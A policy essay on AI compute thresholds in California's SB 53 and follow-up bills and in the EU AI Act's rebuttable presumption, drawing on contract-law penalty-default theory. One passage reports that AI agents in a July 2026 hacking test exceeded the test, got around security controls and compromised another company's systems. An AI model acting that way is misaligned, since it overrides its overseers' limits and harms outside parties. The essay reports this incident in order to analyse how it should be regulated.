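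In its place, the Department of Technology has to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year and send recommendations to the legislature. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider how early a developer can know whether the law applies to it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it, much as the expert group suggested. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make as it implements SB 53. Under the current Act, only the legislature can make that choice, by changing the definitions.

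This makes the law slower to correct. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, a year after the department's first report is due. At the usual rate of progress, the compute needed for a given ability falls to just over a third of its starting level in that year. The legislature can make a law take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote, and SB 27 would need such a vote to start in April 2027.

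There are also good reasons to be wary of giving an agency this power. Weil and colleagues mention unpredictable changes that make it hard for companies to plan, officials who extend a law far beyond its original purpose, and agencies without enough expertise. They recommend regular reviews on a published timetable, proper funding and data for whoever makes the updates, and a purpose clause that limits how the scope may change. Such a clause might confine the law to the most advanced models in at least one field and to models that substantially increase a named risk.

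A purpose clause matters more than it might seem. Suppose an official in December 2026 has to update the 10^26 figure from October 2023. If the purpose is to keep covering models as capable as those the line originally covered, and the compute needed halves every eight months, the new figure is about 4 × 10^24. If the purpose is to cover only the largest training runs, and these grow fourfold a year, the figure becomes

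10^26 × 4^(38/12) ≈ 8 × 10^27

The two answers differ by a factor of about 2,000, although both officials would start from the same figure and calculate correctly. Technical expertise cannot settle which answer the legislature wanted.

Exemptions are another way to correct a line. Weil and colleagues suggest letting a developer drop some duties if its model has been in use for months without contributing to a particular risk, or if people have largely stopped using it. That would help the developer of an unremarkable model above 10^25 without changing the line for anyone else, but it wouldn't address models below the line.

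### Why SB 53 did not clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 began as a test. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of two advanced models and had reduced or disabled their usual safety restrictions. The models went beyond the weaknesses the test covered. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the lawyer Goli Mahdavi describes hundreds of agents that coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's systems.

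SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and so does unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once it reaches the scale in the law's definition. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, but it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

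The break-in did not involve stolen weights, and there is no report that it injured anyone or caused damage on the scale of $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground for reporting it. One could argue that the exclusion for tests does not apply because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the developer would still have to accept that the models had deceived it, and not merely broken out, and that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The state thought the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls it unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met it.

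Compute could also have been an obstacle, since the law would have encouraged but not required a report if the models had been trained with less than 10^26 operations. But a lower compute threshold would have made no difference unless the incident also fitted one of the four descriptions. The legislature had narrowed those descriptions with an amendment, included in the committee's September 2025 list, that limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. Ten months later, that limit appears to have been a bigger obstacle to requiring a report than the compute threshold.

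### California's review and the bills that followed

In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

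The review's main recommendations concern duties and powers, not the number of operations. According to the Governor of California, it proposes that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which now set their own. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and use. They would also have to report more kinds of incident and have a verified way to shut down their models, which the state could order in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help.

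Even if every developer had to meet a baseline, compute could determine which companies need the more expensive tests. The burden on small developers would depend on what the baseline contains. A one-page contact form would hardly trouble them, but a mandatory independent test at every stage of training could bring back the costs that compute thresholds were supposed to spare them.

Newsom's September order also told agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws. One creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Both would help if California later wanted to base coverage on measured capability, since that requires competent testers who do not work for the developer.

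Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December. Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses it, describes it as SB 53 with evaluators embedded in the companies, tougher enforcement, recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, and a compute threshold of 10^25. Cedar and Dogwood would become frontier developers under that threshold, but Elm would not. If AB 1 keeps SB 53's revenue tiers, Cedar would have heavier duties than Dogwood.

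The bill would also reduce the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). That change would not have covered the break-in, since nobody is known to have been hurt. But the bill would make companies disclose loss-of-control incidents like it, which addresses the gap more directly than a lower compute line or casualty figure. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending it and wants to lower the threshold that determines which companies must write safety plans and report incidents.

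Under SB 27, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI progress in further ways starting in July 2027. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps on computing power every quarter. That would be a far more powerful tool than the one the legislature took away from the attorney general in 2025. The arguments about overreach and expertise will presumably return when lawmakers take up the bill in 2027.

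Congress could make much of this irrelevant. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would override, for three years after passage, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced the bill by early December. During those three years, California could not enforce a compute threshold even if it were in the right place, and any correction would have to come from the federal government. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it would fall about 23-fold in that time.

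## Default rules in contract law

No contract covers everything that could happen. A carrier and a customer may agree on a parcel, a price and a destination without mentioning what the carrier owes if the parcel arrives late. If they quarrel over a late delivery, a court can decide the case using a default rule, which applies unless the parties have agreed on something else. Parties cannot opt out of a mandatory rule. In Britain, for example, a carrier and its customer can usually agree to limit compensation for a late parcel, but a business cannot use a contract to escape liability for a death its negligence causes.

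*Contract Law* (Craswell, 1998) describes an imaginary contract that sets out each party's rights and duties in every possible situation. Such a contract would need no default rules, but nobody can write one that complete, so the law cannot do without defaults. Even a court that refused to enforce any contract with a gap would be applying a default rule, namely that neither party owes anything when the contract is incomplete.

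According to *Regulating Opt-Out* (Ayres, 2012), lawyers in the early 1980s still had no accepted pair of terms for default and mandatory rules, and those who wrote articles proposing a rule of contract law rarely mentioned whether the parties could set it aside. Ian Ayres, a professor at Yale Law School, now divides the subject into three questions: whether a rule should be mandatory, what the default should be if it isn't, and what people must do to opt out.

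### What most parties would have agreed to

The traditional advice is to choose the term that most parties would have written for themselves, which lawyers call a majoritarian default. Suppose 1,000 pairs of buyers and sellers make similar contracts, 800 pairs want term A and 200 want term B, and writing a clause to replace the default costs each pair £30. If A is the default, 200 pairs write a clause and spend £6,000 in total. If B is the default, 800 pairs do so and spend £24,000.

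Craswell gives a further reason for the law to supply good defaults for very unlikely events. Hardly anyone will pay to write a clause about such events, so whatever default the law supplies will stay in force.

However, the minority's preference is sometimes the cheaper default. If the 800 pairs use printed forms and can add a clause for £2, while the 200 need a lawyer at £100, then making A the default costs £20,000 and making B the default costs £1,600. Courts can also tailor a default to each case, for instance by requiring delivery within a "reasonable" time. Such a default is a standard rather than a rule, so it fits each case better but has higher costs.

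### Making the better-informed party speak

In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner published an article explaining why a court or legislature might deliberately choose a default that one party dislikes, which they called a penalty default. If that party has to reveal information the other lacks in order to avoid the default, the two can then make a better contract.

The hidden information may be about the law itself. An estate agent usually knows the legal rules on selling houses, and the seller often does not. If the default favours the seller, an agent who wants a different term has to put it in the contract, where the seller can at least read it.

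A default rule can encourage one party to tell the other what it has at stake. The standard example comes from *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A miller hired a carrier to transport a crankshaft that the mill could not run without. The carrier delivered it late, and the miller sued for the profits lost while the mill stood idle. The court refused to award them because the carrier could not reasonably have foreseen the loss. It held that the victim of a broken contract can recover losses that arise in the usual course of things, or that both parties could have had in mind when they made the contract. A customer with more at stake can therefore still recover the full loss if they explain the risk beforehand and the carrier accepts it.

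### The miller's choice in numbers

Suppose that 100 people each send a parcel. Ninety of them would lose £100 if their parcel were late, and the other ten, who are millers, would lose £2,000. With ordinary care, one parcel in ten arrives late. Special care costs the carrier another £50 per parcel and reduces the rate to one in fifty. Carriers compete, so they charge only their costs, including the compensation they expect to pay. The sums below exclude the basic price of carriage.

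Special care costs £50 a parcel. It prevents an average loss of £8 on an ordinary parcel and £160 on a miller's, so it is worth providing only for the miller's, where it saves £110 more than it costs. But the carrier cannot tell a miller's parcel from anyone else's.

If the law makes the carrier pay for every loss in full, the carrier expects to pay, for each parcel,

0.1 × (0.9 × £100 + 0.1 × £2,000) = £29

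and charges everyone that amount. A miller who owned up would have to pay £50 for special care and £40 for the remaining risk, or £90 in all, and so keeps quiet. The other 90 customers pay £19 more than their own parcels cost the carrier. But if negotiating a special term takes £25 worth of effort, they put up with it. The millers' parcels travel with ordinary care, and each of those journeys wastes £110.

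Now suppose that the law limits recovery to the foreseeable £100. The carrier charges £10. A miller who says nothing pays that £10 and bears an average of £190 in uncompensated losses, for a total of £200. A miller who speaks up pays £90 for carriage with special care and full cover, plus £25 for the negotiation, for a total of £115, so all ten millers now have a reason to speak up.

| Default rule | What the millers do | Total cost of care, delay and negotiation for 100 parcels |
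|---|---|---|
| Full liability | Stay silent | £2,900 |
| Liability limited to £100 | Ask for full cover | £2,050 |

The £850 difference is a real saving, not a transfer from millers to other customers, because the carrier now takes special care of the ten parcels that need it.

### When the miller stays silent anyway

If negotiating a special term costs more than £110, the millers are better off saying nothing and bearing the risk. The limit on liability then hurts them, and nobody gains any information.

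A default of limited liability may even make things worse. *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract* (Bebchuk and Shavell, 1991) compares limited and unlimited liability in a formal model. One of its points can be illustrated with 100 customers, 30 of them millers, and a special term that costs £120. Under unlimited liability, so many parcels are valuable that the carrier takes special care of all of them, and the total cost is £6,340. Under limited liability, the millers stay silent and the carrier takes only ordinary care because it is liable for just £100 a parcel, so the total cost is £6,700.

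They also found that a penalty default can be a mistake even when it makes people speak up. If a special term costs £100 instead of £120, each miller saves £10 by speaking up, and all 30 do. The total cost is then £6,400, still £60 more than under full liability. The millers speak up because each compares special care with ordinary care, but full liability would have given every parcel special care without any negotiation.

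Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, described a case in which people stay silent even if speaking costs nothing. Delay does not always cause a loss, although the usual model assumes it does. For example, a late crankshaft costs the miller nothing if a mechanic has not finished repairing the mill. So a customer may be high-risk because they are unusually likely to suffer a loss, even if the loss would be of ordinary size.

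To see why this matters, go back to ten millers and 90 other customers, and suppose that the law limits recovery to £1,000. A delay causes an ordinary customer a £1,000 loss one time in ten, and a miller a £1,100 loss nine times in ten. The carrier expects to pay £10 for an ordinary parcel and £90 for a miller's, so it charges everyone the average of £18. A silent miller pays £18 and bears £9 of uncovered loss on average, or £27 altogether. A miller who speaks up reveals the high chance of a claim as well as the extra £100 at stake. Even with special care, the carrier has to charge

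£50 + 0.02 × 0.9 × £1,100 ≈ £70

The miller keeps quiet because the other customers pay for most of the risk. This is wasteful, since special care would have cut the true cost of a miller's parcel from £99 to £70.

Several scholars replied that this need not happen often. In a rejoinder, *Hadley Reprise*, Adler agreed that penalty defaults can work in perhaps a broad range of circumstances, and claimed only that the range was narrower than people had thought. But a legislature would have to know how likely each kind of customer is to suffer each size of loss, and will rarely have those figures.

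Customers may also distrust the carrier. If there is only one carrier in town, it may raise its price when a miller admits that the mill is idle. In the first example, an increase of £86 would wipe out the miller's gain from speaking.

### What a penalty default needs

Four conditions have to hold together:

- One party knows something relevant that the other does not and cannot cheaply find out. The lawmaker also has to know which party that is, or it may penalise the wrong one.
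- The informed party gains more by escaping the default than it loses by doing so. The losses include time and legal fees, and also any higher price it pays once the other side knows the truth.
- The other party does something useful with the information. Craswell points out that some mass businesses can't adjust their service or their prices for individual customers. If a railway treats every parcel alike, it gains nothing from knowing which ones belong to millers.
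- Those who speak are different from those who stay silent. If half the millers keep quiet, the carrier cannot assume that a silent customer has an ordinary parcel. If every customer's printed form demands full cover, the carrier cannot pick out the millers either.

The level of the penalty also matters. Oren Bar-Gill's *Quantifying Foreseeability* considers a range of customers instead of two kinds, and calculates that when communication is easy, the best cap on damages is well above the average customer's loss, because a very low cap would make too many people go to the trouble of negotiating.

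### Does contract law contain any?

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, discussed theoretical and empirical ambiguities that weaken the case for the *Hadley* rule as a way to reveal information in *Contract Remedies* (1997). In *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006), he denied that contract law has any penalty default rules. Ayres replied in *Ya-Huh* (2006) that it does and should, and discussed dozens of applications from scholarship and the law itself.

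The disagreement is partly about what to call a rule that has more than one justification. In the first example above, the limit on liability suits 90 of the 100 customers, who never lose more than £100 and pay £10 instead of £29. One can call *Hadley* a majoritarian default by looking at those 90 or a penalty by looking at the ten millers, so the case cannot settle the question.

The rule on missing quantities is a better candidate. If a contract for the sale of goods does not state a quantity, courts in many places will not enforce it, which amounts to filling the gap with zero. No buyer and seller would make a contract for zero goods, so the rule is plainly not majoritarian. Ayres and Gertner treated it as a penalty on both parties. Craswell classes it as a formality, a rule that courts choose because it is simple to apply and saves them from guessing. On either view, the rule makes the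 parties state a quantity they would otherwise have left out, which is most of what Ayres needs to show. But the information goes to the court, and neither party was hiding it from the other, so the rule is weak support for the more ambitious theory built on *Hadley*.

In *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, the economist Eric Maskin set aside the state of the law and asked whether penalty defaults have a theoretical rationale. Ayres understood him to be arguing that they are inefficient.

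In *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship*, Ayres told Posner that their wider disagreement over the economics of contract was largely empirical. Evidence has been slow to arrive. In *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale*, Geis (2005) tried to replace the hypothetical shippers with a working model and estimates. He was responding to the complaint that economic theories of contract can support almost any conclusion.

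### How to opt out

How well a default rule works depends on the rules for opting out of it, which Ayres calls "altering rules". For instance, the American Uniform Commercial Code includes in many sales an implied promise that the goods are merchantable, which roughly means fit for their ordinary purpose. A seller can exclude this promise with a clause that mentions merchantability by name, or by selling the goods "with all faults". A vague sentence about limited responsibility may not be enough.

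The procedure for opting out of a penalty default has to inform somebody. In Craswell's example, a party escapes the default through a clause buried in a 30-page contract that nobody reads, so the other party learns nothing. The law could require the party that wrote the clause to point it out and explain it, but if a contract changes twenty defaults, few customers will want to listen to twenty explanations. Many parties would then give up on opting out and keep a default that the lawmaker chose because it was unattractive.

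Lawmakers can also let people undo a choice. American buyers generally have three days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door seller. Ayres notes that people rarely use cancellation rights, so such rights are probably a weak remedy for contracts that buyers never read.

### Why people stay where the law puts them

Many people keep a default even when leaving it looks easy. The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules* reports a talk in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared organ donation in Austria, which presumes that people are donors, and neighbouring Germany, which does not. Sunstein attributed the huge difference in enrolment to these defaults, which he said people keep partly out of inertia.

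Companies negotiating a contract are less likely to keep the default terms out of laziness, but *On the Stickiness of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar and Pottow, 2006) gives another reason why they may keep them. When one side proposes an unfamiliar term, the other side suspects that it hides a problem and either refuses or asks for a better price. For example, a miller who honestly asks for more cover might look like one who makes a lot of claims.

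Stickiness does little harm to a majoritarian default, since most people wanted it anyway. It does much more harm to a penalty default, which is useful only if the right people opt out. The obvious remedy is to make opting out look normal. A carrier could, for example, print a box on every form for the value of the contents. That would address the suspicion Ben-Shahar and Pottow describe, but it would not get Adler's millers to opt out, because they have good reason to leave the box empty.

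Defaults can also be too easy to leave. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, distinguish the effort of opting out from the effort of finding out whether one should. If the choice is hard to understand, some people will opt out without knowing what they are giving up, and the default becomes "slippery". A reviewer on the legal website Jotwell praises an article by Lauren Willis for showing how firms can manipulate the conditions that make defaults stick. For example, a firm that dislikes a privacy default can keep asking customers to click "accept" until they do. The number of people who opt out therefore does not show how many made an informed choice.

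### When there is no common wish to copy

Majoritarian defaults assume that both parties would have wanted the same term. This makes sense for terms that affect the contract's total value. If special care saves a miller £160 and costs the carrier £50, both can gain from it by adjusting the price. But the price only divides the gain, so the miller wants it lower and the carrier wants it higher.

Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, uses the case of Oglebay Norton and Armco, two American companies with a long-term contract for shipping iron ore. Their pricing formula stopped working, and they asked a court to fill the gap. The court found that any price between $5.00 and $7.44 a ton would be reasonable. On a million tons the difference is $2.44 million, and whatever one company gains within that range, the other loses, so considerations of efficiency can't determine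 the price. The court ordered the two chief executives to meet and mediate.

Ben-Shahar proposes filling such gaps with the term that the parties would have reached given their bargaining power, which means favouring the stronger one. He admits that this sounds unfair, but argues that a default favouring the weaker party is futile because the stronger party will insist on a different term next time. He also argues that courts already do something like this when they let one party choose a price within a reasonable range.

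The warning about futility is persuasive for large companies that negotiate every contract, but less so where parties tend to leave the defaults in place. An employer that never gets round to changing its standard contract leaves its workers with whatever the law provides. Courts would also have trouble working out how strong each side had been years earlier.

His proposal for excessive terms has a worse problem. If a term exceeds the legal limit, he would have the court reduce it only to the most one-sided term that is still legal. Suppose the law caps interest at 20 percent and most lenders charge 8. A lender who writes 60 percent into a contract would still receive 20 after losing in court. Replacing the illegal rate with 8 percent would give lenders a reason to stay within the law.

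### Outsiders and people who need protection

All of this assumes that a contract affects only the parties and that they can protect their own interests. When either assumption fails, contract law has a reason to use mandatory rules.

Suppose a factory pays a haulier to remove its waste. Proper disposal costs £800. Dumping the waste in a stream costs £300 and does £3,000 of damage to villagers downstream. The two companies can share the £500 saving if they agree on dumping. A default rule requiring proper disposal would not stop them, because both would agree to contract out of it. A penalty default would do no better, since neither company is hiding anything from the other. The villagers bear the cost but are not parties to the contract. Economists call this an externality, and a mandatory rule deals with it by taking the choice away from the two companies.

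Ayres argues that the law can sometimes take a middle course by letting people opt out but making it expensive. He calls the result a sticky default. In his example, 100 pairs of parties all want to replace a default term with one that harms outsiders. The new term is worth $5 to each of 80 pairs and $100 to each of the other 20. The harm is either $20 or $25 per contract.

| Cost of opting out | Who opts out | Net gain to society if the harm is $20 | Net gain if the harm is $25 |
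|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 100 pairs | $400 | −$100 |
| $5.01 | The 20 pairs that gain most | $1,499.80 | $1,399.80 |
| $100.01, in effect a mandatory rule | Nobody | $0 | $0 |

A small obstacle stops the 80 pairs whose gain is less than the harm they do, and lets the other 20 through. This result depends on every pair doing about the same harm. If each of the 20 pairs that gain $100 did $120 of harm, the obstacle would let through exactly the contracts that the law should stop, at a net loss of about $500. A mandatory rule would then be better, unless the lawmaker could charge the parties for the harm.

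The other reason for mandatory rules is protection, which Ayres calls paternalism. A customer may not read a contract, may misjudge a small risk of a terrible loss, or may have no real alternative. The stronger party writes the contract, so it can remove any default it dislikes. The British ban on excluding liability for negligent death therefore has to be mandatory to protect anyone.

Mandatory protection usually costs the protected party something, because the business can raise its price. Suppose a guarantee costs a shop £30 per customer. If it is worth £50 to customers who overlook it when they compare shops, making it mandatory leaves each of them up to £20 better off. If it is worth only £10 to them, they pay £30 for something they had sensibly done without. Whether a mandatory rule helps therefore depends on why people agreed to go without the guarantee, which the contracts do not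 show.

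## Does default-rule reasoning fit compute thresholds?

The penalty default looks like the most useful part of contract theory for AI law. Suppose a law treats every model above a certain size as dangerous and places expensive duties on its developer, but lifts them if the developer shows that the model is harmless. Developers of harmless models then have a reason to send in evidence, and because developers of dangerous models have no good evidence to send, the regulator learns which models to watch without having to test them all.

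The argument is also a reply to the complaint that a figure such as 10^25 operations is arbitrary. A penalty default need not suit most cases, and in theory it works because the better-informed party dislikes it. So a crude threshold is tolerable as long as developers can avoid its duties by showing that they were covered by mistake.

The EU AI Act comes closest to this design because its threshold creates a presumption that a provider can rebut. A presumption still differs from a default rule, which people can replace simply because they prefer another term. A miller who wants full cover only has to ask and pay for it, whereas a provider that wants to escape the EU's presumption has to prove its case to an official, who may disagree.

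### The presumption in Articles 51 and 52

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model in two cases. The first is when the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is when the Commission decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in the first case. The presumption for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP applies only to the first case.

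Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that plans to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should estimate the total before the main training run starts. The Act's reason, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that developers have to allocate computing resources in advance anyway. The two weeks for notifying the Commission begin when the company knows that the model will cross the threshold, which may be months before training ends. The notice should give the total to two significant figures and explain how the company estimated it. If the estimate were 9 × 10^24, the company would not have to notify the Commission yet, but it should keep track of the total throughout development.

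When it sends its notice, the company can argue that the model will not have high-impact capabilities, or that it presents no systemic risk despite them. The company bears the burden of proof. Because the model may not exist yet, the evidence can include benchmark scores forecast from scaling trends. The Commission also strongly advises companies to describe the model's architecture, size and training data.

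The Commission then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, it must give the company a draft decision, access to the file and a chance to reply. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the company has all the duties of a systemic-risk provider while it waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

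The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, such as the model's size, abilities and number of users. The Commission says in an FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

| Route to systemic-risk status | When the duties start | How the provider can contest it within Article 52 |
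|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP | When the model meets the condition | Arguments sent with the notice |
| Designation under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Request for reassessment after six months, with new reasons |
| Designation after the provider failed to notify | When the model met the condition, so in effect backdated | No reassessment procedure; the Commission may also fine the provider |

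The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models of the day, and expects the required level of ability to rise over time. The 10^25 threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it, so more and more of the models above it should have a good case for an exception. A new model with the abilities of GPT-4 from 2023 should get one easily.

But the procedure is better at showing how a model ranks than how dangerous it is. Winning would show only that the model is well behind the leaders, and it could still be dangerous. The Commission might have to use its power of designation for such a model, but that power also requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the leading models.

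A developer cannot get an exemption by making its model safer. In the Commission's view, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests is still a systemic-risk model, because reducing the risk is one of the developer's duties and does not remove the need for those duties. That seems right, since people can sometimes disable safeguards.

### Rebuttals and designations so far

No rebuttal or designation had become widely known by early December 2026, which is weak evidence that none has happened. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection, but not the arguments it has accepted or rejected. Outsiders might notice a successful rebuttal only because a model was missing from the list.

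The European Commission could not punish anyone until August 2026. It describes a period before then in which its AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. A company that doubted whether its model belonged in the category could presumably raise the matter with the AI Office first.

Designation does not seem to have been urgent either. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports, based on an internal document, that the Commission had given low priority to new rules on the criteria for designating models. The Commission can still designate models under the existing criteria in Annex XIII. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) puts a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities.

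The Commission has long known that it might need both powers. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, and that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. He thought the threshold should change over time and that the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks.

### Penalty defaults in environmental law

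Bradley Karkkainen, an American law professor, applied the idea of penalty defaults to environmental regulation at the 2006 symposium where Posner and Ayres argued about contracts. An environmental agency usually knows less about a factory or a forest than its owner knows or could find out. Karkkainen's approach is to impose a harsh rule until the owner offers something better and supplies the information to support it.

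The US Endangered Species Act is one of the main examples. It forbids killing or harming endangered animals, which can include destroying their habitat. Since 1982, landowners have been able to apply for a permit to do some incidental harm, for instance while building houses. The application must include a conservation plan that describes the likely harm, the steps the owner will take to reduce it and the money available for those steps. Without the ban, few builders would pay biologists to survey their land.

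The survey creates new knowledge, while a miller who mentions an idle mill only passes on something the miller already knew. AI regulators need new knowledge too, because a developer may not know what its model can do until it pays for tests.

The same law also shows how owners can avoid such a rule without revealing anything. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied forests in North Carolina where the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird, nests in old pines. In a 2003 paper, they found that landowners near known colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger. An owner without old pines will have no woodpeckers and needs no permit. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below a 10^25 threshold would be avoiding the rule in much the same way.

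Proposition 65, which Californian voters adopted in 1986, is another much-discussed example. It requires a business to warn people before exposing them to a chemical on the state's list of substances that cause cancer or birth defects. A business is exempt if it can show that an exposure to a carcinogen poses no significant risk, or if it meets a similar test for a substance that harms reproduction. As in the EU's procedure, the burden of proof is on the business. But a warning sign costs much less than a toxicology study, so many businesses put up a sign without finding out whether they need one, although some manufacturers changed their products. A penalty default can therefore fail to produce information if accepting the penalty is cheaper than investigating.

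### What developers know

A penalty default works only if the developer knows something that the regulator cannot easily find out. AI meets this condition because developers have their training records, test results and a history of what went wrong, while even a well-informed outsider misjudged the compute behind Anthropic's models by a factor of about three. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a report that the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and where these affected the EU.

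The developer's information advantage is smaller when it sends its notice. A miller knows that the mill is idle, but a developer that has not yet trained its model can only forecast what the model will be able to do. The developer still has better data for that forecast than the Commission does.

### How a developer can get out

The EU's exit is narrow, and many developers have little reason to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that systemic-risk duties cost a company $5 million a year, that the Commission takes six months to decide, and that the model remains in use for 18 months. A successful argument saves one year of duties. If the chance of success is one half and the argument costs $1 million to prepare, the expected gain is

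0.5 × $5 million − $1 million = $1.5 million

Now suppose that the company already has another systemic-risk model. It has to pay most of the cost anyway, so an exemption for the new model saves perhaps $500,000. The expected gain becomes

0.5 × $0.5 million − $1 million = −$0.75 million

Contesting the default is therefore useful mainly to a company with one borderline model. The largest laboratories know most about advanced AI but have the least reason to contest the default. A company that does contest it may have to tell the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced, which probably contradicts what its sales staff tell customers.

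Before the duties began, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revised threshold and a rebuttal mechanism, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Article 52 already had a procedure for exceptions, so they presumably thought that procedure was too limited.

Under SB 53, a developer cannot change its status by proving that its model is harmless. It can stay outside the law only by using less compute, and it can avoid the heavier duties by earning less. The state learns nothing about what the model can do from either choice. The New York and Illinois laws have the same problem. These laws get information by requiring companies to publish it, and a legislature does not need the theory of penalty defaults to justify that.

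Companies do have a choice about how to comply. Under SB 53, large developers write their own safety frameworks, and they can report incidents under a federal scheme instead if the state has approved one. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a provider in the EU can sign the code of practice for general-purpose models or meet the same duties in another way.

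Default-rule reasoning fits the code of practice fairly well. The code resembles a set of standard terms, and the Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. A company that declines, as Meta did in July 2025, has to show what it does instead, and the AI Office may learn something from its explanation that the code's drafters did not know. But this helps to justify the code, not the 10^25 threshold, because a company above the threshold has the duties whether or not it signs.

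### Whether the regulator can judge the evidence

A carrier that learns a mill is idle knows to take more care of the parcel, but a regulator that receives 200 pages of benchmark forecasts has to decide whether to believe them.

Suppose that 30 models cross the line in a year and 20 of them are harmless. The developers of all 20 ask for an exemption, and so do the developers of four of the ten dangerous models. Exempting a harmless model saves $5 million, while exempting a dangerous one causes an expected $100 million of harm. If the regulator judges each request correctly with probability *a*, the procedure is worth, in millions of dollars,

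20 × a × 5 − 4 × (1 − a) × 100 = 500a − 400

The public gains $50 million if the regulator is right 90 percent of the time, but loses $100 million if it is right only 60 percent of the time. Below 80 percent, the public would be better off if the law allowed no exemptions. These figures are invented, but the required accuracy is high because of a reasonable assumption that exempting a dangerous model does much more harm than regulating a harmless one.

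The Commission is now better equipped to judge such evidence. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate will advise the AI Office on testing. The Commission has also issued a new regulation on how it may evaluate models with outside experts' help. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on 10 August 2026 and also covers the technical means by which providers must give access.

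The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, says that providers of systemic-risk models got further questions about their extra duties. Since then the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If those reports are right, the evidence is getting harder to judge while the Commission is still learning how to judge it.

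Most of that evidence still comes from the companies. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil-society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

Providers have been slow to publish even the required summaries of their training data, although anybody can check whether a summary exists. Five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and estimated that another 20 models should have had one, a preliminary count that puts about a third missing. It is much harder to tell whether a company has been honest about what its next model will be able to do.

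The EU has had a similar problem with chemicals. Under its 2006 REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year generally has to register safety data before selling it, and supply more data at higher tonnages. This gives companies a strong incentive to disclose, but the law at first required the EU's chemicals agency to check only at least 5 percent of the files. German authorities later found that many files on high-volume chemicals lacked required data, and in 2020 the Commission raised the minimum to 20 percent.

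### Silence below the line

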